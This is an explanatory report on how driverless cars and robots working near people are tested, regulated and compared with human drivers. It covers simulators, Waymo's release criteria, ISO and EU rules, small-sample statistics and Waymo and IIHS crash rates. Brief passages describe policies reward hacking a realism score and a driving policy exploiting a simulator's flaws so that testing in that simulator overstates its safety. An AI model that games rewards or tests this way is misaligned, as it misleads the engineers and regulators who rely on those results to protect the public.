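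Waymo's examples of simulated events include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Waymo points out that such events are almost impossible to record in large numbers, so it also has few recordings to check the simulations against. If the car drives into the simulated flood, engineers learn of a possible fault, but if it stops, they still don't know whether it would stop for a real flood, which might look different to its lidar. Waymo says the model is highly realistic but has published no measurements of its accuracy.

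Raquel Urtasun, who founded the Canadian self-driving vehicle company Waabi, told Axios that the company's simulator had a realism score of 99.7% (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*). The score comes from Waabi's own paired testing, which compares how the same driving system behaves in the real world and in simulation. Axios does not report the formula, the number of scenes or how Waabi chose them.

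A paired test is a good check on simulated sensors and steering, but it can cover only scenes that somebody has recorded or can safely stage, which excludes most serious crashes. An average score can also hide rare failures. A simulator that was perfect in 99.7% of scenes and useless in the other 0.3% could miss every failure that happens once in a million scenes. The score therefore can't support a claim about crash rates unless testers also know where the simulator still differs from reality.

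Simulated people are harder to check than simulated sensors. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes the score used in Waymo's public simulation contest. The simulator produces 32 versions of a recorded scene, and a program sorts the values of features such as speed and distance to other road users into 20 ranges. A recorded speed that falls in a range containing half of the simulated speeds gets 0.5. Combining these numbers gives a score for how well the simulated traffic covers what people really did.

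Ahmadi and colleagues used this score as a reward to fine-tune a traffic model and got the best result so far. But training on a score opens it to reward hacking, which makes it less useful as an independent check. The score also depends mostly on ordinary driving, which makes up most of the recordings.

Traffic that looks realistic by such a measure may still crash too much. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, note that the best models in the 2024 contest had a collision rate of about 4%, while the recorded drivers had almost no collisions. An engineer looking for a failure that happens once in a million scenes would have to find it among tens of thousands of crashes caused by the simulator. The team's own agents, trained by self-play, collided in 0.44% of cases, but they did not learn to copy human drivers, so they may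 drive less like people.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

A policy can learn to rely on a simulator's mistakes, and testing it in the same simulator will not reveal this. Suppose simulated pedestrians always look towards the car before they step into the road. A policy can learn to slow down only when someone looks towards the car. The more it is tested with those pedestrians, the more confident the developer will become in it, but it will fail to slow down for a real person who steps out while looking at a phone.

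Testing a policy on scenarios kept out of training can reveal whether it has memorised particular scenes. But the simulated pedestrians in those scenarios have the same habits as the ones in training, so the test can miss a policy that relies on those habits. A different simulator is a better test if another team built it from other data. Gigaflow's policy, for example, did well in three simulators that it had not trained in. Real driving is an even better test. A developer can use simulation to predict how often the car will brake hard or stop for no reason in a new area, then compare the prediction with supervised drives there. Such events are common enough to measure within weeks, but a simulator that predicts hard braking accurately may not predict serious crashes accurately.

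### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its system by reviewing twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues set out.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily somebody could attack the service, and with what harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement |
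| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that others start, compared with the attentive-driver model |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and needless slowing |
| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
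| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Every known software bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and deadlines for dealing with them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend them |

Some of these criteria balance others. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure could do well on collisions, but it would do badly on impeded progress and might cause crashes behind it. Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one number because it has no reliable way to add up such different risks. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, though single events have blocked releases.

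Each method has an owner, who reports the results and recommends targets. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit a release, for example by excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage or updating a few cars first. Starting with a few cars limits the harm from a rare fault, but those cars may not drive far enough for the fault to appear.

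Favarò and colleagues do not publish Waymo's targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use.

### Which old evidence survives retraining

Retraining a driving network changes many of its parameters at once. Engineers may retrain it to make the car merge more smoothly, but the new parameters may also affect how the car responds to cyclists, and nobody can find that out by reading the parameters.

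Suppose the old version drove 10 million miles without a serious crash. With 95% confidence, its serious crash rate is below 0.3 per million miles. If the new version has driven 100,000 miles without one, its own record rules out only rates above 30 per million. The old miles are relevant only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Even if they choose the same action in 99.9% of recorded scenes, any new crashes could all come from the other 0.1%.

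Earlier tests of the brakes and cameras still hold for a new version of the software if the hardware is the same. The scenario library and recordings of other road users also remain useful. The old version's test results do not apply to the new one, so engineers have to run the scenarios again. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo still uses data from earlier versions where it is relevant to the car's behaviour, but relies on it less when more has changed. They give no general rule for deciding what is still relevant.

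Lee's differential extension of adaptive stress testing searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not. With the new network as the first system and the old one as the second, it can find faults that retraining has introduced. As with any such search, finding no faults does not prove that there are none.

### What the standards and regulators require

Two industry standards shape most safety cases. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Developers have to identify the situations that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk in the known ones, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must address, and requires independent assessment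 and monitoring after release. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests.

The United Nations took a similar approach in rules that its vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others do not. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release.

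The rules contain few fixed thresholds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says the manufacturer must argue in a safety case that no unreasonable risk remains. Authorities can examine the simulations and demand further tests. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also make manufacturers document each simulator's purpose and limits. Much will depend on how strictly each authority judges the arguments, and guidance for the authorities was still in draft when the forum voted. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

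In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The EU has had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for small production runs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises them, and a company takes legal responsibility for how they drive. In 2025 the government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

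In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none yet covers how well an automated system drives. States fill part of this gap. In California, for example, the motor vehicle department approves the vehicles Waymo may use and the area and conditions in which they may drive, according to a company filing.

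The federal regulator, NHTSA, wants to add driving tests. It plans to identify skills that a driverless car needs and find objective, repeatable tests for each, according to an entry published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA scheduled its first request for public comments for October 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

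Anyone with a suitable track could repeat such a test, while judging a safety case requires access to the company's data. But a developer that knows the exact test can train for it, and its car may fail when one detail changes, as the CoinRun agents did. A regulator could reduce this risk by varying speeds, positions and timing, and keeping the final values secret until the day of the test. This would give the manufacturer less certainty than Morrison wants it to have.

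### Who should judge the evidence

A US company can currently build the simulator, train the car in it, set the targets and decide whether the car has met them. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that "we are not doing enough testing" to know whether simulated worlds are good enough. She expects that using simulated data both to build these worlds and to validate them will cause deaths. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, asks where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another.

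Recent failures give the critics some support. Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Human drivers meet both situations regularly, so a thorough scenario library should include them. The failures don't show whether Waymo had left these situations out, simulated them badly or accepted a poor result.

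Waymo replies by pointing to its safety record, which at the time covered 127 million driverless miles. That record is evidence about versions already on the road, but it can't show that a simulator will predict how the next version will behave. A company that has not launched yet has no such record. Waymo could strengthen its argument by publishing the crash rates it predicted before each release alongside the rates it later observed. Favarò and colleagues describe making this comparison but give no figures.

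They also describe internal checks in which a separate team of safety experts writes the safety case and a reviewer who took no part in it looks for bias, but all these people work for Waymo. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a car is ready, and offers the company's method as a model for other companies and regulators.

Urtasun defends Waabi's simulator but accepts part of the criticism. She thinks regulators may come to use simulated driving tests, and that companies should first have to prove their simulators are realistic. An outside body would then have to choose the scenes for the paired tests, because a company that picks its own can leave out the ones its simulator gets wrong.

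## Testing robots that work near people

Companies can compare driverless cars by crashes per million miles because the cars have similar shapes, follow the same traffic laws and do the same job. Robots have no such common measure, because even identical robots can do different jobs. One arm may pack boxes behind a fence while another hands tools to a worker, and testers learn little about the risk of handing over a chisel from thousands of hours of safe packing. Testers also can't count all contact with people as a failure, as they would for a car, because a robot that helps somebody out of bed has to touch them. They must decide how much force is acceptable.

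Public data on how many hours machines spend near people are also scarce. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires governments to report accidents and serious near misses for certain kinds of machine, but not the hours needed to calculate accident rates.

Robot safety engineers have relied more on limiting the harm a robot can do to a person when it malfunctions than on statistics like those for car crashes.

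### Fences, distance and force

The oldest method is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. The robot's program can then be badly wrong without hurting anyone, as long as the fence holds and the gate switch works.

Robots that share a space with people need other protection. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before they touch. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time, and the arm covers 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking. The robot must start reacting while they are still at least 1.1 m apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

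Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people, but only gently. The kinetic energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg has 5 joules at 1 m/s and 1.25 joules at 0.5 m/s. Engineers measure the force and pressure of a collision and compare them with limits for the part of the body the robot might hit.

Almost every machine also has an emergency stop button. Under the Machinery Regulation, this is a backup to other protection, because somebody has to notice the danger and press it in time.

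### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write and was the first major revision since 2011, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the complete installation, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal.

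The 2025 edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for functional safety, which is the reliability of the controls that protect people. It adds a test for measuring the greatest force a Class I robot can exert, and requirements for cybersecurity where an attack could make a robot dangerous. It also includes rules on sharing a workspace that ISO had published separately in 2016.

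The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, only an application can be validated as collaborative. The same force-limited arm, running the same software, may be safe beside a worker when it holds a sponge but dangerous when it holds a knife. The company that installs the robot therefore has to assess the tool, the workpiece, the layout and the task together.

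This is difficult for a general-purpose robot that takes spoken instructions, because its owner may give it a new task every hour, and each one could be a new application. The standard is also written for workplaces that are closed to the public and have only working adults in them, so it does not cover a home with a toddler.

None of the clause headings in Part 1 is about machine learning. Engineers can put a learned policy on such a robot and leave the protection to separate functions that limit the robot's speed, range of movement and stopping distance. Like safety filters, these functions are meant to work whatever the policy does. This suits an arm bolted to the floor because it has a simple safe state, standing still.

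### Why switching off a humanoid can be dangerous

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If somebody cuts the power, it falls.

If the robot weighs 70 kg, stands 1.7 m tall and topples like a rigid, uniform pole, the fall releases about 580 joules, more than 100 times the energy of the moving arm described above. The top of the robot hits the ground at about 7 m/s. A real robot's knees would probably fold, changing the fall's path and speed, but a person standing within reach could still be badly hurt. The robot might also drop whatever it was carrying.

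The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. Brakes that lock when the power fails can help a conventional arm meet all three requirements, but cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall.

The robot could instead stop its task and keep balancing, or lower itself into a crouch before it switches off. The regulation allows a stop that leaves the motors powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. But both need a charged battery, working joints and a controller that can still balance. If the balance controller is faulty, the robot may be unable to do either. The remaining options are to make the robot lighter, pad it, or keep people farther away than it can fall, which again requires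 a fence.

Existing standards largely do not cover this problem. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a new one. According to the proposal, companies are already using balancing robots, but the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industrial settings.

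The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It leaves out robots in homes and other non-industrial settings, and a separate Part 2 will deal with installing the robots. ISO listed the standard as a working draft in June 2025 and by June 2026 had moved it to a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, reported in September that ISO had announced no publication date. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer has to argue from general principles that its humanoid stops safely.

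### How EU law treats "self-evolving" machines

If a trained policy keeps a humanoid robot upright, stopping the robot safely depends on that policy, so engineers can no longer rely on conventional controls alone to protect people. European law is stricter about learned components when people's safety depends on them.

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It excludes ordinary road vehicles and machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so it may not cover many of the robots in published experiments. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these systems among six high-risk categories, alongside products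 such as vehicle lifts. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirm that a notified body has to examine them.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the regulation also requires that:

- the control system does not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space
- software that ensures a safety function can record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer must keep available for a year
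- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe
- the manufacturer's risk assessment covers the ways in which the machine is expected to change

The independent assessment applies only to the learned safety system. A laundry robot could fold shirts with a learned policy and avoid the assessment if a conventional speed limiter protected the people around it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to avoid using learning in safety functions. This is much harder with a humanoid that relies on learned balance to avoid falling on somebody.

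The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", and nobody has settled what the term means. A robot that keeps retraining itself in a customer's factory seems to fit. Most policies have fixed parameters once they leave the laboratory, and it is less clear whether these fit. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the evolution happened during training and shows in operation, so most machine-learning components would probably count. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this broad reading. A narrow reading would exclude policies with fixed parameters, even though fixing the parameters does not make a policy's behaviour in unfamiliar situations any easier to predict.

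Four industry associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the rules on learned safety systems, partly because of this uncertainty. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, European trade unions objected in November 2025 that independent assessment was crucial for machines with such systems. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason.

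The Commission's guide to the regulation is supposed to settle such questions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide, on subjects such as vibration and seat restraints. The drafting group had not yet agreed on its text about AI safety functions, less than three months before the regulation applies.

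In July 2026 the European Union exempted AI in machinery from the main requirements of its AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes the exemption as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

Under the regulation, a digital change, such as an update, can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. If a manufacturer planned from the start to retrain its robot's policy every month, the retraining might never count as a substantial modification, however much the robot's behaviour changed.

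### What ten successes in a row can show

An assessor also needs to know how to read the test results that robotics researchers publish, which often rest on very few attempts.

Suppose a robot succeeds in all of its ten test attempts. If its true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten successes is r¹⁰. At r = 0.74 this is 0.05. A robot that succeeds less than 74% of the time would therefore achieve a perfect score in fewer than one in 20 such tests. Statisticians call 74% the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit. For n successes without a failure, it is

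0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds in all 100 of its test attempts could still fail 3% of the time. At that rate, a robot handling 500 parcels a day would drop or misplace about 15.

In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues compared a baseline, trained by reinforcement learning on real robot arms, with three versions that had extra human help. They tested each final policy ten times, and the table gives the number of successes.

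| Task | Baseline | Practice from difficult positions | Human-guided exploration | Replay of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping a desk | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moving a bowl | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Unfolding a mat | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Scooping rice | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Half of the 16 results are perfect, but ten successes in ten trials are only enough evidence for a success rate of at least 74%. Nine successes support a rate of at least 61%, eight at least 49% and seven at least 39%. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would still score ten out of ten in about a third of such tests.

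The differences between methods are just as uncertain. In the rice task, the baseline succeeded ten times and demonstration replay seven times, but two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in five. Pooling the four tasks helps only a little. Human-guided exploration succeeded 39 times out of 40 and the baseline 35, and a gap that large would also arise by chance about one time in five.

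Zhai and colleagues overstate these results. They write that human guidance and demonstration replay both reached 100% on all four tasks, but their table contradicts this. The table also gives an average of 95% for practice from difficult positions, although the four entries average 90%. The samples are too small to show which kind of human help worked best, but they still support the paper's larger finding that practice raised success from about 30% to about 90%, because a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

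A confidence limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, so more attempts under those conditions would not reveal a drop in performance under others. In a separate experiment on five tasks, Zhai and colleagues trained their model on demonstrations and then replaced the room lights with coloured flashing ones. Average success fell from 75% to 57%.

### Blind comparisons and learned simulators

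Running thousands of attempts on one robot is slow, so researchers have started to share the work. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a task and a scene, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. A statistical model then ranked the policies using more than 600 of these comparisons, much as chess ratings rank players.

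Hiding the policies' names matters because the evaluator also resets the scene. An evaluator who wants one policy to win may put the cup slightly closer to its gripper or overlook a clumsy grasp. Letting evaluators choose their own tasks also makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Atreya and colleagues found that the method ranked policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. But a ranking only compares policies with each other, so the best of seven may still fail too often to be useful.

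Other researchers test policies inside a learned world model, which generates video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action. The policy uses that video to choose its next action. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind checked such a simulator against more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

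A simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict the wrong success rates. If three policies succeed 90, 80 and 70% of the time in reality and 45, 40 and 35% in the simulator, the two sets of results are perfectly correlated, but every prediction is half the true value. A developer could use this simulator to choose a policy but not to decide whether the policy was ready for a factory.

Large-scale testing also needs a way to judge each attempt. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to estimate a task's progress from pairs of images. They scored it by how well its estimates followed the true order of the images, with 1 as a perfect score. After seeing one example of the task, it scored 0.89 on recordings of successful attempts and 0.44 on recordings of failures, so it usually detected that the failures were different. These averages do not show how often it would mark a failed attempt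 as a success, the error that would matter most in a test.

### Measuring harm as well as success

Most benchmarks for robot policies don't account for danger to people, and neither do the rewards used to train RECAP and RL-100. A robot that folded a towel perfectly while its elbow hit somebody would score higher than one that harmlessly dropped the towel. Zhai and colleagues, for example, measured success and the speed of learning in their trials on real robots, but not contact force or distance from people.

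Counting injuries would be an impractical way to test whether a robot is safe near people. A robot would have to complete about three million tasks without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes less than one injury per million tasks. At one minute per task, that would take a single robot almost six years of continuous work near people.

World models could help testers look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. Google DeepMind used its simulator to search for actions that would break safety rules. A simulated video can show a gripper about to close on a hand but not how hard it would grip, so testers still have to measure the force on real hardware.

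Testers can measure many causes of injury directly. They can push a dummy hand into the robot's path at different moments, record the force of each contact, and time how long the robot takes to stop with its heaviest load at full speed. ISO 10218 already includes required methods for measuring stopping time and distance. A benchmark could report the success rate along with the robot's smallest distance from a person and its largest contact force.

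## Crash rates of driverless cars on public roads

Serious crashes are so rare that a driverless fleet has to cover a very long distance before its crashes per mile prove much.

### How many miles prove anything

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as people. They used a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet has the same rate, the probability that it drives n million miles without a death is

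e^(−0.0109 × n)

A fleet with the human death rate would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance could easily be luck. The probability falls to 5% when 0.0109 × n reaches 3.0, at about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one.

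One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Public reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving its cars in those areas during that period. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit another, which ran into the back of an empty Waymo car standing in traffic, according to a company statement to NBC Bay Area. In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a slowing Waymo car from behind and fell, and another car then struck the rider, according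 to Waymo's report to the regulator, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A third death occurred after that period, in Dallas in August 2026. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo car.

Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused these crashes, but the two earlier ones still belong in the count, because human statistics also include drivers who did nothing wrong. However, the figure of 1.09 is a poor match for this count because it is a rate of deaths, and a crash that kills one person can involve two drivers. A better comparison is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of the five areas, excluding motorways. At that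 rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's record is therefore some evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes, but that evidence would be much weaker if the public reports had missed one. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

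### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Crashes that injure people without killing them are common enough to compare between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, and data on human drivers' crashes from state police records. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

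| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. An injury is "serious" if the police report describes it as incapacitating. When Waymo can't obtain the police report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so a few serious crashes could be missing from the first row.

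A comparison of Waymo with human drivers has to use crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo records only its own cars' miles and crashes, so its rate should be compared with the once-in-100-miles figure. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using crashes per mile for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous relative to them as it is.

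Waymo also adjusts the human rates in two ways. Its taxis spend much of their time in busy districts where people crash more often, so it weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its cars drive there. With data to July 2024, Waymo (2025) found that this raised the human rate by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. The second adjustment applies to the last four rows of the table, which count injuries of any severity. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

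Correcting for unreported crashes and weighting by location are both reasonable, but they make Waymo's advantage larger. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Removing the location weighting too would leave a reduction of about 66%, if the weighting still has the effect it had in 2024. The national estimate of unreported crashes may also be wrong for these cities, and Waymo's confidence intervals do not include that uncertainty.

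The result for serious injuries does not use the correction for unreported crashes, but it rests on only three events. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Three crashes are then consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.62 to 8.77 over the same distance:

- With an average of 0.62, three or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time.
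- With an average of 8.77, three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

Dividing the interval by the 58 expected crashes gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The interval would include no reduction only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high. Disputes about how to adjust the benchmark can therefore change the size of the advantage, but are very unlikely to eliminate it.

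By Waymo's definition, the three crashes should include the two fatal ones. That leaves one crash with a serious but non-fatal injury, while human drivers would have had around 50 such crashes. So the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence that they have fewer fatal ones.

The types of crash also changed. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. Rear-end crashes fell by less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of the injury crashes. Careful driving is less effective at preventing crashes in which another vehicle hits the car.

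### The Insurance Institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, set out to compare all crashes serious enough for a police report, including those that injured nobody. Companies with driverless cars had to tell NHTSA about tiny scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so a direct comparison would have been unfair to them.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened away from public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had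 to agree, and they discussed the other cases until they reached a decision. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven 50.0 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. This is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Los Angeles makes up a far larger share of the driving in the human average than of Waymo's mileage up to then, but weighting the areas by Waymo's mileage changes the reduction only to 67%.

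Teoh and colleagues' reading of the descriptions was subjective, and they checked it against signs of police involvement in the reports. These appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had judged too minor. At these percentages, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. This suggests that their method counted too few crashes, although they conclude that it probably counted too many. If the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the police would have been involved in about 83 instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human one. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so these figures probably overstate the undercount.

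In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, which was 40% below the rate for human drivers, but that difference could be chance. The sample was also too small to show whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do, because three crashes would be unsurprising whether Waymo's true rate was a third of the human rate or triple it.

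### Why the two analyses differ by city

When both analyses count injuries, their results agree well overall but not for individual cities. The numbers in brackets show how many crashes Waymo had in the IIHS study.

| Area | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower (31) | 82% lower (7) | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower (25) | 76% lower (5) | 90% lower |
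| Los Angeles | 71% lower (6) | 78% lower (2) | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (2) | No crashes, but only 0.8 expected | 84% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower (64) | 81% lower (14) | 82% lower, including Atlanta |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there by the end of 2024. It had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's own analysis covers 21 million miles in Austin and is much more informative.

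In San Francisco, the disagreement comes more from the crash rate used for human drivers than from the rate for the cars. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense city itself. Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there. Without its correction for unreported crashes, the rate is 4.6, which is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure of 1.3. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the choice of area matters less, the two benchmarks are nearly identical once the same correction is removed. Waymo's is 1.33 in Phoenix and 1.70 in Los Angeles, and the IIHS figures are 1.36 and 1.75.

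Waymo's narrower benchmark seems fairer for San Francisco, because taxis operating downtown should be compared with other vehicles downtown. IIHS chose the wider area partly because its boundaries are simple to define and the mileage data already exist. The IIHS estimate for San Francisco is also imprecise, since 25 crashes are consistent with a reduction of between 4% and 58%.

According to Waymo, police records in California systematically omit crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are when a study counts every police-reported crash. The IIHS data fit this explanation. Around San Francisco, 53% of the recorded crashes by human drivers injured or killed somebody, compared with 29% around Phoenix, where police also record less costly damage. This helps explain why Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study grows from 35% to 76% when only injury crashes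 count.

### Objections to the comparison

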